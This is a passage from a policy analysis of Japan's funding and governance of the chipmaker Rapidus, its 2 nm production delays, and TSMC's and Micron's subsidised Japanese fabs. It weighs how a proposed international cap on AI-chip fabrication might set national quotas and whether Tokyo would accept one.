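| Total | 2,454 | 2,604 | about 2,904 |

Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* counts what the government had approved by April. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), citing the broadcaster NHK, adds the June purchase. The ¥2.9 trillion in the Nikkei report matches METI's plan through fiscal 2027, which includes money the Diet had not yet approved. Adding October's ¥400 billion would bring the total to about ¥3.3 trillion by fiscal 2029. The factory transfer should not be counted separately, because the research money largely paid for the factory.

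Rapidus needs much more than this. METI's summary puts the cost of the 2 nm generation at over ¥4 trillion, of which about ¥2.6 trillion is for research and ¥1.6 trillion is for investment in mass production. The 1.4 nm generation and its successors would cost at least ¥3 trillion more. That total of ¥7 trillion is well above the roughly ¥5 trillion the company expected earlier, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025).

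Rapidus hopes to raise around ¥1 trillion of this from private shareholders, borrow at least ¥2 trillion, partly under state guarantees, and contribute some of its own revenue. Private shareholders had invested about ¥175 billion by the spring of 2026, so Rapidus still has to raise most of the ¥1 trillion.

### What the state owns and what it can stop

The government has supplied nearly 60% of the company's share capital but normally casts only 11.5% of the votes. METI limits the IPA's share of the vote to one percentage point more than the largest private shareholder's, which makes the state the biggest voter without giving it control. Most of the IPA's other shares carry no votes. The advisory council wanted managers to be free to decide quickly, and worried that visible state control might, for political or diplomatic reasons, make it harder for the company to attract customers and capital.

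In a crisis, the non-voting shares can convert into voting ones. The triggers are likely insolvency, the long incapacity of a top manager, and serious misconduct such as false accounts, but the state must first try to resolve the problem in talks with the company. The state's share of the votes would then rise to as much as 60%, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). METI wants two-thirds, which is needed to pass the most important resolutions, such as a merger.

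The IPA also holds a "golden share", a single share that lets it veto thirteen kinds of decision, including dissolving the company, issuing shares, merging, selling an important part of the business, and signing contracts that affect its core technology. METI's published criteria allow a veto if a decision would endanger economic security or the aims of chip policy.

None of the thirteen items covers how many wafers Rapidus makes or for whom. If Japan joined a cap, the government would probably need a law or a licence condition to enforce it, since the golden share only lets it block decisions the company proposes. But if a cap ruined Rapidus's business plan, the share would let Tokyo stop the company from closing or from selling itself to a foreign rival. The state could then pay to keep the fab open as a security reserve.

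Tokyo would also negotiate any cap as Rapidus's largest shareholder. A quota that lowered the company's value would lower the value of the public's stake. METI, the ministry with the most expertise on chips, would be advising the cabinet on a treaty that could ruin its own investment, which would give it a strong interest in opposing the cap. Its advice need not prevail, since the foreign and finance ministries would have views too.

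### One project in a ¥370 trillion strategy

Rapidus has kept its funding under three prime ministers. Fumio Kishida's government backed its founding. In November 2024, Shigeru Ishiba's government adopted a framework promising at least ¥10 trillion of public support for AI and chips over seven years. Sanae Takaichi has since made the company a pillar of her growth policy. All three come from the Liberal Democratic Party, so this is weaker evidence than support from rival parties would be, but it suggests the project has support beyond any one leader.

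Takaichi's strategy projects more than ¥370 trillion of investment in Japan by fiscal 2040, across 17 fields and 62 products and technologies. Cabinet Office minutes from a June 2026 meeting describe the total as a cumulative estimate of public and private investment, which ministries compiled partly by asking companies what they expected to spend, so it is not a budget. The Prime Minister's Office assigns ¥80 trillion to physical AI and semiconductors. *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* (Yu, 2026) gives a larger figure, presumably because it covers the whole field of AI and chips.

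The strategy's budget rules may matter more than the headline number. *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy* (Li, 2026) reports that the government approved the strategy in July and relaxed long-standing spending limits to fund it. Ministries may now request money for strategic investment without a ceiling and plan it over several years. Fields especially important for economic security would have a separate account. If Rapidus gets its money this way, a later government would find it harder to let the support lapse quietly.

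If Japan signed a fabrication cap, it would be agreeing to slow the market growth on which it has based its industrial policy. METI expects the world chip market to grow to about ¥190 trillion by 2035, and cites a forecast of some ¥3,000 trillion of cumulative investment in AI infrastructure by 2040. The ¥40 trillion sales target for 2040, with an interim goal of ¥15 trillion in 2030, depends on capturing part of that growth.

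### The argument for refusing

Together, these facts make a strong case that Tokyo would reject a cap. Japan has committed about ¥2.6 trillion to a single company. Its leaders have told the public that the company must succeed, and have persuaded more than thirty firms to invest alongside the state. As of December 2026, production is planned to start in ten to sixteen months. A cap based on past output would class Japan as a country that does not make leading-edge chips, after it had paid for most of the 2 nm research but before it had sold any 2 nm chips.

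After the 1986 semiconductor agreement with Washington, a second agreement that restrained Japan while its competitors stayed ahead would be very hard to defend in the Diet.

The weak part of this case is the money already spent. Japan can't recover it by signing or refusing, so it is not by itself a reason to do either. Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing the fab costs another ¥4 trillion and that the business would then be worth ¥6 trillion without a cap or ¥3 trillion with one. Japan would gain ¥2 trillion by finishing without a cap but lose ¥1 trillion by finishing with one, so under a cap it would do better to stop. The cap therefore costs Japan ¥2 trillion, however much Tokyo has already spent. If the business would be worth only ¥4 trillion even without a cap, Japan would gain nothing by finishing, so the cap would cost it nothing.

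A finance official who doubted Rapidus might even welcome a treaty. Japan could cancel the roughly ¥700 billion of planned research support and share purchases, avoid guaranteeing loans that the company might never repay, and blame the treaty instead of its own judgement. The appeal would depend on Rapidus's chances of success, and the evidence on its yields and customers is mixed.

Political commitment is different because its consequences lie in the future. A minister who has called failure unthinkable would have to answer for it in the Diet and at elections. Failure would also directly affect Hokkaido. METI's progress report *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) counts 51 chip-related companies that have decided to open offices or other sites in and around Chitose, and more than 2,200 construction workers on the site each day. The firms that invested in February would be slower to join the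 next national project. These are real reasons not to sign, even for a government that privately expected Rapidus to lose money. They also strengthen Tokyo's position in a negotiation, because other governments would have reason to believe its threat to stay out.

In November, February, April and June, Akazawa said in almost the same words that Rapidus must succeed. The repetition shows a settled government line, but the four statements are hardly separate evidence of how firm the commitment is. The official documents are more careful than the speeches. The advisory council told the government to monitor Rapidus at least every three months, to provide further money only after confirming that it was still needed, and to reconsider support if a serious problem could not be fixed. It also asked for regular checks on how policy changes abroad might affect the company, which would easily cover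 a fabrication cap. The growth strategy likewise accepts that some projects will not go as planned and proposes to judge each field as a portfolio.

Japan has also let a national chip champion fail before. Elpida received public support after the 2008 financial crisis and still went bankrupt in 2012. The sums are much larger this time and the rhetoric is much stronger, and the memory of Elpida may make ministers more determined, but the case shows that Tokyo can stop supporting a struggling chipmaker.

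Japan therefore has the strongest case for refusing a cap that gives Rapidus no quota or denies it machines, since either would defeat its aim of autonomy as well as its hope of profit. It has a weaker case against a cap that leaves room for a working fab in Hokkaido, which could still serve as insurance against the loss of Taiwan even if it never made much money. The case also depends on when a cap is negotiated. If Rapidus keeps to its schedule, by 2030 it will have two years of output to count towards a share, and Japan would be negotiating to protect existing production.

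## Doubts about Rapidus and its progress so far

Rapidus has already pushed back that schedule for the chips a cap would cover. On 3 December 2026 the company said it would make some 2 nm chips by March 2028, as planned, but would not make others until the fiscal year ending in March 2029 or later. The delayed chips are the high-performance designs for AI data centres, according to a Nikkei article cited in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). Even without another delay, Rapidus would have been making AI chips for only nine to twenty-one months by the start of 2030.

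Many people in the industry never expected Rapidus to get that far. If they are right to doubt it, Japan would lose less from a cap, because Rapidus would have stayed small anyway.

### The generations Japan skipped

Sceptics first point to Rapidus's lack of experience. By going straight to 2 nm, it has skipped every FinFET generation from 16 nm to 3 nm. TSMC, Samsung and Intel spent those generations learning to etch tall, thin structures, run EUV machines around the clock and trace faults through hundreds of process steps.

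In a transistor, the voltage on a gate switches the current through a channel on or off. As the channel gets shorter, the gate loses some of its control and current leaks through even when the transistor is off. In a FinFET, the gate touches the channel on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides. This gives the gate better control, so the chip can run at a lower voltage and waste less power.

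These transistors are hard to make. The fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches them into narrow stacks, and then dissolves the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended. It fills the gaps, only a few nanometres high, with the gate material. If the sheets vary in thickness or residue remains, transistors on the same chip will behave differently.

METI sees the change of design as Japan's opening, and some outside analysts agree that it weakens TSMC's dominance. Patel and Koch (2024), in *Clash of the Foundries*, wrote that TSMC's future dominance was not guaranteed because FinFETs had reached their limits. But they also wrote that Samsung had had poor yields since 7 nm, that Intel was still early in its recovery, and that neither was winning large orders on its newest nodes. Both companies had made all the earlier generations and had far more engineers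 than Rapidus. Their difficulties are probably the best reason to doubt that a newcomer can succeed.

### A process from a research laboratory

Rapidus's process derives from one that IBM announced in 2021, and the two companies became partners in December 2022. IBM no longer mass-produces chips, having handed its fabs to the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in 2015. A research laboratory can succeed with a few good wafers, but a foundry has to make thousands of nearly identical ones every week. Rapidus has to work out mostly for itself how to produce at that scale and consistency.

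Rapidus has at least taken the technology transfer seriously. More than 150 of its engineers went to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024, and roughly 80 later returned to Chitose to tune the process for production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. In April 2023 the company also joined the core partner programme of imec, a Belgian research institute with its own pilot line.

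The imec link matters mostly for the 1.4 nm generation. Imec believes the finest 1.4 nm layers need High-NA EUV, a newer and larger type of ASML machine that can print them in one exposure instead of several. The MIRI draft's equipment clause would apply to that purchase too.

### What Rapidus has built

The company's record in construction is good, and the sceptics rarely dispute it.

| Date | Milestone |
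|---|---|
| September 2023 | Construction of the fab, called IIM-1, begins in Chitose |
| December 2024 | ASML delivers the first production-grade EUV machine in Japan |
| April 2025 | The EUV machine makes its first exposure and the pilot line starts |
| July 2025 | The first 2 nm gate-all-around transistors work |
| Early 2026 | Early customers reportedly receive a first version of the design kit |
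| April 2026 | The prototype line for packaging begins full operation |

Rapidus went from breaking ground to a working transistor in 22 months. The building is now finished, and engineers have moved from testing single machines to testing how wafers travel between them, according to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, an analyst's note based on a company briefing.

Working transistors show that IBM's process was successfully transferred to Hokkaido, but they are weak evidence about yield, the share of finished chips that work. Rapidus has published no yield figure. The density claims that drew attention in September 2025 don't measure yield either, only how tightly a designer can pack transistors. Wang, in *Weekly news roundup*, gave early specifications of 237.31 million transistors per square millimetre for Rapidus's process, 236.17 million for TSMC's and 184.21 million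 for Intel's. The half a per cent difference between Rapidus and TSMC is too small to matter.

The packaging line has received little publicity, but it could prove valuable because AI chip designers have few alternatives to TSMC's. Rapidus's interposer, the layer that wires the dies together, is also still a prototype, made on a square panel 600 mm wide, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). Such a panel has about five times the area of a 300 mm wafer, and large rectangular interposers waste less of it around the edge.

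### Why it promises speed

Rapidus's promise of quick delivery rests on processing wafers one at a time, whereas a furnace in most other fabs might take a hundred at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that a furnace takes four hours per batch and a single-wafer machine does the same job in three minutes per wafer. The furnace would finish a hundred wafers in four hours, and the single-wafer machine would need five. But a customer who wants five test wafers would get them from the single-wafer machine in fifteen minutes, while the furnace would take four hours plus however long it took to fill. A 2 nm process has hundreds of steps, so the extra waiting accumulates.

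Engineers can also change a setting after one bad result instead of a hundred. Rapidus feeds the data from each wafer into AI models, which it expects will help raise yields faster. But the fab needs more machines for the same output.

This suits a customer who makes many small batches of custom chips, or who wants to correct a design quickly. It suits Rapidus's own finances less well, because a leading-edge fab costs nearly as much to own when it stands half empty. METI puts investment in 2 nm mass production at ¥1.6 trillion. Spread evenly over five years, which is an assumption, that comes to ¥320 billion a year:

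- at 25,000 wafers per month: about ¥1.1 million per wafer
- at 6,000 wafers per month: about ¥4.4 million per wafer

Materials, wages and power add to that cost. Rapidus could charge extra for speed, but probably not enough to cover a fourfold difference. A small quota under a cap would do Rapidus the same damage as a shortage of customers, unless it could fill the rest of the fab with chips the cap did not cover.

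### Against TSMC, Samsung and Intel

Rapidus's three rivals already make chips of the 2 nm generation.

| Company | Process | Start of volume production | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N2 | Late 2025 | Stable production for Apple since the summer |
| Samsung | SF2 | 2025 | In production |
| Intel | 18A | 2025 | In production, mainly for its own processors |
| Rapidus | 2HP | October 2027 to March 2028 for standard chips; April 2028 or later for AI chips | Pilot line |

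Rapidus is about two years behind TSMC in standard chips and about three years behind in the chips that matter most for its sales. It plans to start production at roughly 6,000 wafers per month and reach 25,000 within a year. TSMC has several sites, which it calls "gigafabs", that can each process more than 100,000 wafers per month, though not all of them make leading-edge chips.

Rapidus may still trail TSMC at the next node. It wants to begin building a second fab in fiscal 2027 and to make 1.4 nm chips there in 2029, while TSMC is aiming to start 1.4 nm production in the second half of 2028, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Eyes 2029 1.4nm Production with 2nd Hokkaido Fab* (2025). Kazunari Ishimaru, Rapidus's chief technology officer, hopes to cut the lag to about six months at 1 nm, TrendForce reported in March 2026. To do that, Rapidus would have to develop each new generation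 faster than TSMC, the most experienced company in the business, and it does not yet have the profits to pay for that work.

Being late does Rapidus less harm while chips are scarce, and SemiWiki describes a market in which demand keeps exceeding supply at the most advanced nodes. Fierce Sensors reported that Henri Richard, who runs Rapidus's American subsidiary, argues that chip designers would benefit from having four foundries to choose from and from spreading their geopolitical risk. Richard has a commercial interest in saying so, but the shortage makes his argument reasonable. The shortage may end before Rapidus can sell AI chips, though, since the incumbents are also adding capacity.

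### Sixty conversations and a camera chip

In April 2025 Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said the company was talking to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*. By early 2026 he put the number of companies in talks at more than 60, most of them foreign, and around ten had received preliminary price quotes. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Secures ¥167.6B Private Funding* (2026) adds that many investors were still waiting to see how Rapidus progressed. As of July 2026, no company had signed an agreement for large volumes, according to Tom's Hardware.

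Rapidus has some smaller deals. Nikkei reported in the spring that Canon had ordered image-processing chips for digital cameras. Fujitsu plans to have Rapidus make an AI processor, and observers expect IBM's Japanese subsidiary to use the fab as well. Tenstorrent, a North American chip designer, agreed in 2023 to help develop an AI accelerator for use in devices rather than data centres. Qualcomm has since considered buying Tenstorrent, which could put Tenstorrent's choice of foundry in doubt.

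These deals are limited evidence of demand for Rapidus. Canon, Fujitsu and IBM Japan all own shares in the company, and METI is paying Fujitsu up to ¥58.5 billion and IBM Japan up to ¥17.5 billion to develop their chips. Fujitsu's processor might use the 1.4 nm process, in which case it could not enter production before 2029. A foundry's first customers often have ties to it, and the state may be right to help them, but these orders do not yet show that companies without such ties or subsidies prefer Rapidus.

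They are probably small, too. Suppose Canon needed three million camera processors a year, each measuring 100 mm², and half of the dies worked. A wafer would hold about 640 dies, 320 of them good, so the order would take about 780 wafers per month, or 3% of the fab's full capacity. Rapidus would need thirty more customers of that size to fill the fab.

In *Rapidus: We Want to Serve TSMC's Customers, But We Won't Be Like TSMC*, Shilov thought Rapidus would find it hard to win even five customers with significant 2 nm orders in 2027, because few companies can afford to design chips for a leading-edge node. He added that even if the node disappointed, the project might still be worth something to the government by opening the way for successors and for Japanese chip designers.

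Other assessments are harsher. In April 2026 the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes ran a headline in which an expert gave Rapidus a 5% chance of success. That figure is hard to reconcile with the progress in Chitose if success means shipping working chips, but it is more plausible if success means making money in competition with TSMC. Economists at the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors Asian economies, reportedly found that committed funding still fell short of the roughly ¥5 trillion needed for stable 2 nm production.

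### The trouble with memory cells

The doubts became more specific in the autumn of 2026. On 10 November Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had not yet produced the working SRAM cells it needed by the summer to start production on time. The next day Jiji Press reported that the company was considering a one-year delay (Heaton, 2026, *Rapidus: A Full Guide to Japan's 2nm Foundry*).

*Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) describes a process with good transistors but bad memory. SRAM, or static random-access memory, is the fast memory inside a processor. Each cell stores one bit, usually in six transistors. Four of them form a loop that holds a 0 or a 1, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. The cell can lose its bit if the transistors in the loop don't match closely, and designers pack the cells as tightly as the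 process allows, so the memory can fail even when the transistors are otherwise good.

AI chips are affected most because they contain so many memory cells. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has a 50-megabyte cache, which takes about 420 million cells, or 2.5 billion transistors at six per cell. If only one cell in a million failed, each chip would have about 420 faulty cells. Designers include spare rows and columns, but these can replace only a limited number of faulty cells.

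Rapidus replied on 11 November that it was still working towards production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that its research details were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). Two days later, METI minister Akazawa insisted that the project was going to plan, citing a September assessment by outside experts. *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026), in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, accused him of accepting that assessment uncritically and argued that the real problem was the process design kit.

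A design kit is the set of files customers use to design their chips. It contains rules for how close together two features may be, models of how the transistors behave, and ready-made blocks such as memory. Rapidus had planned to offer one kit for cars and robots and another for AI data centres, both in fiscal 2026. Faisal reports that it now expects to deliver the standard kit as early as the start of 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028.

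A Rapidus spokesperson attributed the delay to customers, saying that AI was advancing quickly and chip designers kept raising their technical requirements, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). This is probably true but incomplete, since TSMC serves the same kind of customers and is shipping their chips. Global Times' *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026) cites Nikkei's reporting, which also mentions problems with stable production and slow improvement of the memory cells. The same account supports Rapidus on one point, since TSMC also issues several kits and begins with the easier products. Rapidus has given up its unusual ambition of launching everything at once.

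The November reply was right about standard chips but wrong about AI chips, for which Jiji's figure of a one-year delay was nearly right. Even the new date looks optimistic. Customers usually need a year or more to finish a leading-edge design once they have a stable kit, and the wafers then spend several months in the fab. If the high-performance kit arrives in 2028, large numbers of AI chips are more likely in 2029 or 2030.

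Rapidus had planned to make chips for AI data centres first, then for cars and robots. Under the new schedule, it will start with small volumes for cars and robots. Nikkei expects the change to make the company's targets for cash flow and a stock market listing harder to reach. Satoshi Oyama, a semiconductor analyst who heads the Japanese consultancy Grossberg, told the newspaper that Japan's hope of offering the world an alternative to TSMC depends on whether 2 nm production starts smoothly.

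### The case for spending the money elsewhere

A critic could accept that Rapidus will eventually make good chips and still think the public money would be better spent helping Japan's equipment makers in the large markets where they are still weak. Companies such as Tokyo Electron already sell to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so a few more points of market share in etching or deposition would bring in revenue whichever foundry won. It would also make Japan harder to replace, so by METI's standard of indispensability it might be a better investment than a fourth foundry.

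There are two good replies. First, Japan's equipment makers are profitable and can pay for their own research, so a subsidy might only replace money they would have spent anyway. Second, etching machinery would not give Japan processors if a war cut off Taiwan. The first reply is an empirical guess that METI could test with smaller grants. The second holds only if Rapidus raises its yields, because a fab that cannot make reliable memory cells would do little to make up for lost Taiwanese supply.

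A cap would not clearly favour this alternative, because equipment makers would lose orders too. Materials suppliers would be safer, because fabs use photoresist and wafers for as long as they run.

### Whether weakness makes Tokyo more willing

If the sceptics are right, a cap would do Rapidus little harm. Its known orders include a camera processor and an accelerator for devices, which a cap limited to data-centre chips would probably not cover. But the high-volume orders the company hopes for are mostly for chips that a cap would cover, so it would lose a lot if the sceptics are wrong.

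In the invented example used earlier, a cap reduced the value of a successful Rapidus from ¥6 trillion to ¥3 trillion. If a failed Rapidus is worth nothing with or without the cap, the cap's expected cost is ¥3 trillion multiplied by the chance of success. That is ¥150 billion for an official who believes the chance is 5%, and ¥1.5 trillion for one who believes it is 50%.

But a cap could also change Rapidus's chance of success. Suppose the chance is 20% in an open market, so that the business is worth an expected ¥1.2 trillion. Suppose also that a cap with a quota reserved for Rapidus raises the chance to 50%, because TSMC isn't allowed to expand and the customers it can't supply need another foundry. The expected value is then ¥1.5 trillion. Since the cap halves the value of success in this example, a reserved quota raises the expected value if it more than doubles the chance of success.

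That argument works only for a company with good chips and few customers. If Rapidus fails technically, it can't use its allowance, and if it is thriving, the allowance only holds it back. A cap should therefore appeal most to Tokyo if, around 2029, Rapidus has solved its yield problems but still has no large customer.

At least at first, though, a minister who has just told the public that everything is on schedule cannot easily ask foreign governments to protect Rapidus from competition. In October Akazawa said the government was ready to keep supporting the company until it could stand on its own, and in November he denied the delay. Two statements by one minister are limited evidence, but they suggest that Tokyo's first response to bad news is to repeat its commitment. In a negotiation, Tokyo would probably demand a quota for the full 25,000 wafers per month, whatever its officials privately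 expected.

Rapidus's delays also give Japan a reason to put off signing. Each delay pushes AI chip production in Hokkaido further past any base period that ends soon, so Tokyo would want either a later base period or a later treaty. A struggling Rapidus probably makes Japan slower to sign but easier to satisfy in the end, provided the government can accept a small quota without admitting that the company was going to be small anyway.

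FACTA has predicted that the Chitose plant will instead become a TSMC factory. The state could veto such a sale with its golden share. If it allowed the sale, Japan would have a leading-edge fab run by the company with the largest claim to a quota, and Tokyo would have much less need to demand a quota for a latecomer.

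## TSMC's Kumamoto plants as a second route

TSMC already runs one fab in Japan and is building another beside it. The new plant is due to start making 3 nm chips in December 2028, so the first advanced AI chips made in Japan could well come from TSMC rather than Rapidus. If a cap allowed for that plant's production, Tokyo might worry less about a quota for Rapidus's fab in Hokkaido.

### Who owns JASM and what the subsidies require

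TSMC's Kumamoto business belongs to Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), a joint venture founded in December 2021. Sony had asked TSMC in 2020 for a dedicated plant to make the logic chips that work alongside its image sensors. According to METI, once every partner has paid in its capital, TSMC will own about 86.5% of JASM, Sony 6%, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. The Japanese state owns no shares in JASM.

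It has instead offered subsidies, first "to secure a stable supply of chips" during the shortage of the early 2020s, as The Japan Times (2022) reported. The two plants have changed a good deal since METI approved them:

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| METI's approval | June 2022 | February 2024 |
| Original process nodes | 22/28 nm and 12/16 nm | 6 nm and 12 nm, plus unsubsidised 40 nm |
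| Original capacity, wafers per month | 55,000 | 48,000, or 63,000 with 40 nm |
| Original investment | $8.6 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Maximum subsidy | ¥476 billion | ¥732 billion |
| Original date of first shipments | December 2024 | October–December 2027 |
| Revised plan, October 2026 | 45,000 wafers per month at 22/28 nm | 6,000 wafers per month at 3 nm, as a first phase |

The subsidies cover around 40% of the original cost. In return, DIGITIMES reports, the second plant must stay in production for more than ten years, and JASM must buy half its silicon wafers from Japanese manufacturers and more than half of its other supplies from companies established in Japan. METI's published summary of the plan gives looser terms, under which JASM promises to buy wafers mainly from Japanese suppliers and to "pursue" the 50% goal for other materials, and a foreign company with a factory in Japan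 counts as local. NEDO's *Specified Semiconductor Funding Program* says the state research agency pays the subsidy only after JASM reports on its progress, so the government keeps some leverage while construction continues.

The first plant opened on time but has had a slow start. JASM's revenue in its 2025 financial year was ¥72.4 billion, or about $462 million. At an assumed average price of $3,000 per wafer, that equals about 12,800 wafers per month, less than a quarter of the original capacity. The comparison is a little unfair because JASM was still installing machines that year, but demand for car chips was also weak, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026). TSMC now plans to stop making 12/16 nm chips at the first plant, which would leave it with only its older processes.

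### From 6 nm to 3 nm

When the first plant opened in February 2024, TSMC expected to start building the second by the end of that year and have it running by the end of 2027. Together, the two plants would process more than 100,000 wafers per month, according to insideHPC's *TSMC Opens JASM Chip Fab Subsidiary in Japan* (2024). Construction started late, in October 2025, when TSMC reached an agreement with the town of Kikuyo, according to TechNode (2025). At that point, the plan was still to make 6 nm chips there by the end of 2027.

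On 5 February 2026 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told Prime Minister Takaichi that the plant would make 3 nm chips instead. He cited worldwide demand for AI. Yomiuri Shimbun put the new investment at $17 billion. Taiwan's economy ministry, which must approve TSMC's large foreign investments, accepted the change in March. Tseng reported that the ministry expected 15,000 wafers per month and a start in 2028.

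METI approved the new plan on 16 October, but for only 6,000 wafers per month, with production starting in December 2028. According to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), this is a first phase, and the plant's final capacity will depend on how much more the Japanese government pays. The 15,000 wafers in Taipei's approval may therefore describe a later phase, though neither government has explained the difference. Even 15,000 is less than a third of the 48,000 wafers in the 2024 plan.

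As of December 2026, the plant is under construction, and its 3 nm process, first-phase size and starting date have official approval. Its full size and the final subsidy are still undecided. METI has asked for the extra money in the fiscal 2027 budget, which the Diet has not yet passed.

TSMC has higher priorities than Kumamoto. It plans to open another 3 nm fab in Tainan, southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). By the time the Japanese plant starts production, TSMC will have been making 2 nm chips for three years and should be starting on 1.4 nm.

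### What Japan gets from a foreign-owned fab

The Prime Minister's Office wrote on X in February that having "the world's most advanced semiconductor factory in Japan" was very important for economic security, as Chan (2026) reported. This was somewhat exaggerated, since TSMC was already producing 2 nm chips in Taiwan. A Yomiuri editorial, reposted as QOSHE's *Taiwan Chipmaker’s New Factory* (2026), more accurately called the chips close to the most advanced. Still, no other fab in Japan has firm plans to make 3 nm chips, and TSMC knows how to make them reliably.

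Japan's claim on the plant's output in a crisis rests on fairly weak promises. Under the plans that METI approved for both fabs, JASM would raise output in a shortage by using its machines more fully, and TSMC would "discuss in good faith" any request from Tokyo for more supply to Japanese customers. But a busy 3 nm fab has no idle machines, and both companies must also honour their existing contracts. METI originally planned for mainly Japanese customers. Now that TSMC has redesigned the plant for AI demand, it will probably sell more of the output to American chip designers, whose contracts could prevent it from redirecting chips to Japanese customers.

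A war over Taiwan would be harder still, because Kumamoto would keep its building and machines but could lose the engineers, spare parts and process updates that come from TSMC's headquarters. It might also have nowhere to package the finished dies. *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC has had a packaging research centre in Japan since 2021 and is expanding its work there. However, a research centre can't package millions of chips.

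Earthquakes are also a risk. Chen's *TSMC: JASM utilities back to normal* (2026) reports that a magnitude 7 earthquake struck Kumamoto on 28 July 2026. Builders returned to the second site the next day, while engineers at the first plant had to inspect and recalibrate their equipment. That plant was running normally again by 4 August, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). But the two fabs stand side by side, so a worse earthquake could stop both.

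The local economy has gained more visibly. The original plans promised 1,700 jobs at each plant, about 1,200 of them for people from the region, and chip production on Kyushu has risen by 60% since TSMC announced its arrival. However, *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) found that local suppliers have won only a limited share of the new spending. The second plant should also give Japanese engineers experience with FinFETs, the transistor design that Japan's own companies missed. Rapidus could later hire some of these engineers, or it could end up competing with TSMC for them.

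Japan does not control JASM, because the three Japanese shareholders will together hold only 13.5%, far less than the third they would need to block a major resolution. TSMC chose the new process, and METI approved it eight months later, after the company had cut the plant's planned subsidised capacity by seven-eighths. METI can influence later decisions by offering or withholding money, but it has no equivalent of its golden share in Rapidus.

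The Taiwanese government also has a say. It approves TSMC's investments abroad, and it owned 6.4% of the company and held one of its ten board seats when METI approved the second plant.

### Micron's memory plant in Hiroshima

METI has made a similar bargain over memory, offering Micron up to about ¥713 billion for three generations of DRAM production in Hiroshima (METI, 2025). The largest grant, ¥500 billion, supports a line for 40,000 wafers per month that should ship its first chips in the summer of 2028. *Japan grants up to JPY536 billion subsidy to Micron* (Chiang and Hsiao, 2025) gives a slightly higher total for that project because it includes development as well as production.

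The MIRI draft treaty would put HBM production under inspection. METI's list describes the Hiroshima product only as DRAM, so the treaty's reach there would depend on how many of those dies Micron put into HBM. Inspectors would have to track the dies, possibly to a packaging plant in another country. If an agreement also limited HBM output, Japan would face the same question over Hiroshima as over Kumamoto, but with an American owner instead of a Taiwanese one.

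### Whose output would it be?

The MIRI draft does not specify how to divide a limit, so negotiators would have to decide how to treat a foreign-owned fab. An agreement could count chips by where they are made, which would put Kumamoto's output under Japan's allowance, or by the nationality of the fab's owner, which would put it under Taiwan's. It could also give allowances directly to companies and let TSMC decide which of its fabs to use.

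Adding the Kumamoto plant to the earlier example, which uses invented figures, shows how much this matters. The assumptions are again that the cap and the incumbents' capacity are both 50,000 wafers of AI chips per month, that governments divide the cap in proportion to installed capacity, and that both Japanese fabs could use every wafer for AI chips.

| Installed capacity in Japan | Japan's allowance if location counts | Japan's allowance if ownership counts |
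|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto 6,000, Rapidus 6,000 | about 9,700 | about 4,800 |
| Kumamoto 15,000, Rapidus 6,000 | about 14,800 | about 4,200 |
| Kumamoto 6,000, Rapidus none | about 5,400 | 0 |

If quotas depend on where a plant is located, Tokyo has a strong reason to pay for a larger Kumamoto plant before the counting date, because each machine it subsidises would also add to Japan's quota. It would also have a fallback if Rapidus failed. If quotas depend on who owns the plant, enlarging Kumamoto would reduce Japan's quota slightly, and Japan would have to rely on Rapidus. Under either rule, Japan would get no quota for Kumamoto if the base period ended before December 2028.

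Japan would want Kumamoto counted as Japanese if countries with more capacity received larger quotas, but as Taiwanese if negotiators gave each country a fixed cap. Suppose Japan's cap were 10,000 wafers per month. Rapidus could make only 4,000 if Kumamoto's 6,000 counted as Japanese, but all 10,000 if they counted as Taiwanese.

If Japan didn't count Kumamoto's output as its own, whoever held the allowance could leave the plant idle. A Taiwanese government with too little quota for its own fabs would have a strong reason to favour them over a plant in Japan. If TSMC held the allowance, it would also have to consider its American fabs. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is more than fifteen times the reported cost of the 3 nm plant in Kumamoto. The ten-year production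 condition would offer little protection, since TSMC could meet it by making phone processors instead of AI chips.

Counting chip production by location would instead cause trouble inside Japan. METI would have to divide one national allowance between Rapidus, which it partly owns, and TSMC, which it paid to come to Japan. Favouring Rapidus could lead TSMC to make its next investment elsewhere, while a larger share for TSMC would leave Rapidus short of its most valuable orders.

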